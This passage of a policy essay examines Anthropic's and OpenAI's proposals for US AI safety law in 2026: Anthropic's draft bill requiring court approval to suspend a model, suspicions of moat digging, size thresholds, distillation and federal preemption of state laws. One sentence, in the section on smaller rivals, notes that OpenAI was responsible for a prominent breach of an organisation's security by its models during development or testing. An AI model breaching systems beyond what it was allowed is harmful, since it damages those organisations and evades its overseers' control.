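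Anthropic had a more specific reason to fear the government. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In October journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given some members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge first, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

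Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to court first. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also saw an honest reason for the difference, because a president who disliked a company could abuse emergency powers. thezvi concluded instead that Anthropic was protecting its business. The events of June support both interpretations, because requiring a judge's approval would protect Anthropic from unfair orders but also delay justified ones.

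### Would the rules hurt smaller rivals?

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies' requests sounded like "moat digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Fortune (2026) reported similar suspicions in August, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to notify any organisation whose security their models breached during development or testing. OpenAI had just been responsible for the most prominent such breach, so the rule would burden it at least as much as its rivals.

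Both companies' proposals exempt small developers. Lehane wants federal safety duties to cover only a "handful" of laboratories. Anthropic's framework covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The rules would give an advantage to start-ups far below these limits. A speed limit on only the most advanced models would also let slower companies catch up, so the leaders should oppose one if their aim were to stay ahead.

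The suspicion that large companies use safety rules to exclude smaller ones is more plausible for companies just above the limits. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said leading companies already do the tests in Illinois's SB 315 voluntarily, according to SoylentNews' *Here's why Anthropic and OpenAI are on board with Illinois safety testing*. A new entrant would have to build a testing program that Anthropic already has. But Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed the bill because of what it called untested auditors. Google is a large company, so its trade group's opposition does not fit the suspicion neatly.

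Policy on downloadable models could affect competition more. Willison notes that OpenAI signed a July letter supporting such models and Anthropic did not. Amodei says Anthropic has never asked to ban them, but he wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A crackdown would reduce theft and misuse, and also make it harder for cheaper competitors to copy Claude.

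### One federal rule instead of many state rules

OpenAI wanted a single national rule before the break-in. In August 2025 it warned Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety, and compared such a patchwork to obstructing the space race (OpenAI, 2025). By 2026 it was supporting state laws that resembled one another, in the hope that Congress would copy them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" and presents it as a path to strong national standards, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to oppose any state law that goes further.

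The Massachusetts Senate considered making large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, three times as often as in Illinois. OpenAI warned that the proposal would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* suggests that Anthropic was more favorable. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported the independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation, so it apparently objected to how the state would require them.

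It is less clear that OpenAI wants the federal rule to be weak. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company backed mandatory audits in the FRONTIER Act. That bill would also let an official halt a release. Lehane also said OpenAI would support a Senate proposal on catastrophic risk, or "whatever we can get through". But the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override the main state safety laws, so OpenAI would get the uniformity it wanted along with the stricter duties.

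Anthropic changed its position more visibly. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its draft bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. By then critics had attacked the draft and voters had elected a Congress less likely to override the states, so the change may reflect conviction, embarrassment or a new estimate of what could pass.

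Groups with no AI revenue at stake asked for more regulation than Anthropic did. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media said that the government, rather than AI companies, should set binding standards, and that states should be able to add to them. Anthropic's draft left more of the standards to developers because it gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules.

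Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He pointed out that federal law already overrides some state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and that the draft preserved state liability law. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that did not limit regulation by the states or the federal government. If he is right, a company that sincerely wants a federal safety law may have to offer such limits to get one, and its bill would look much like one written to avoid state regulation.
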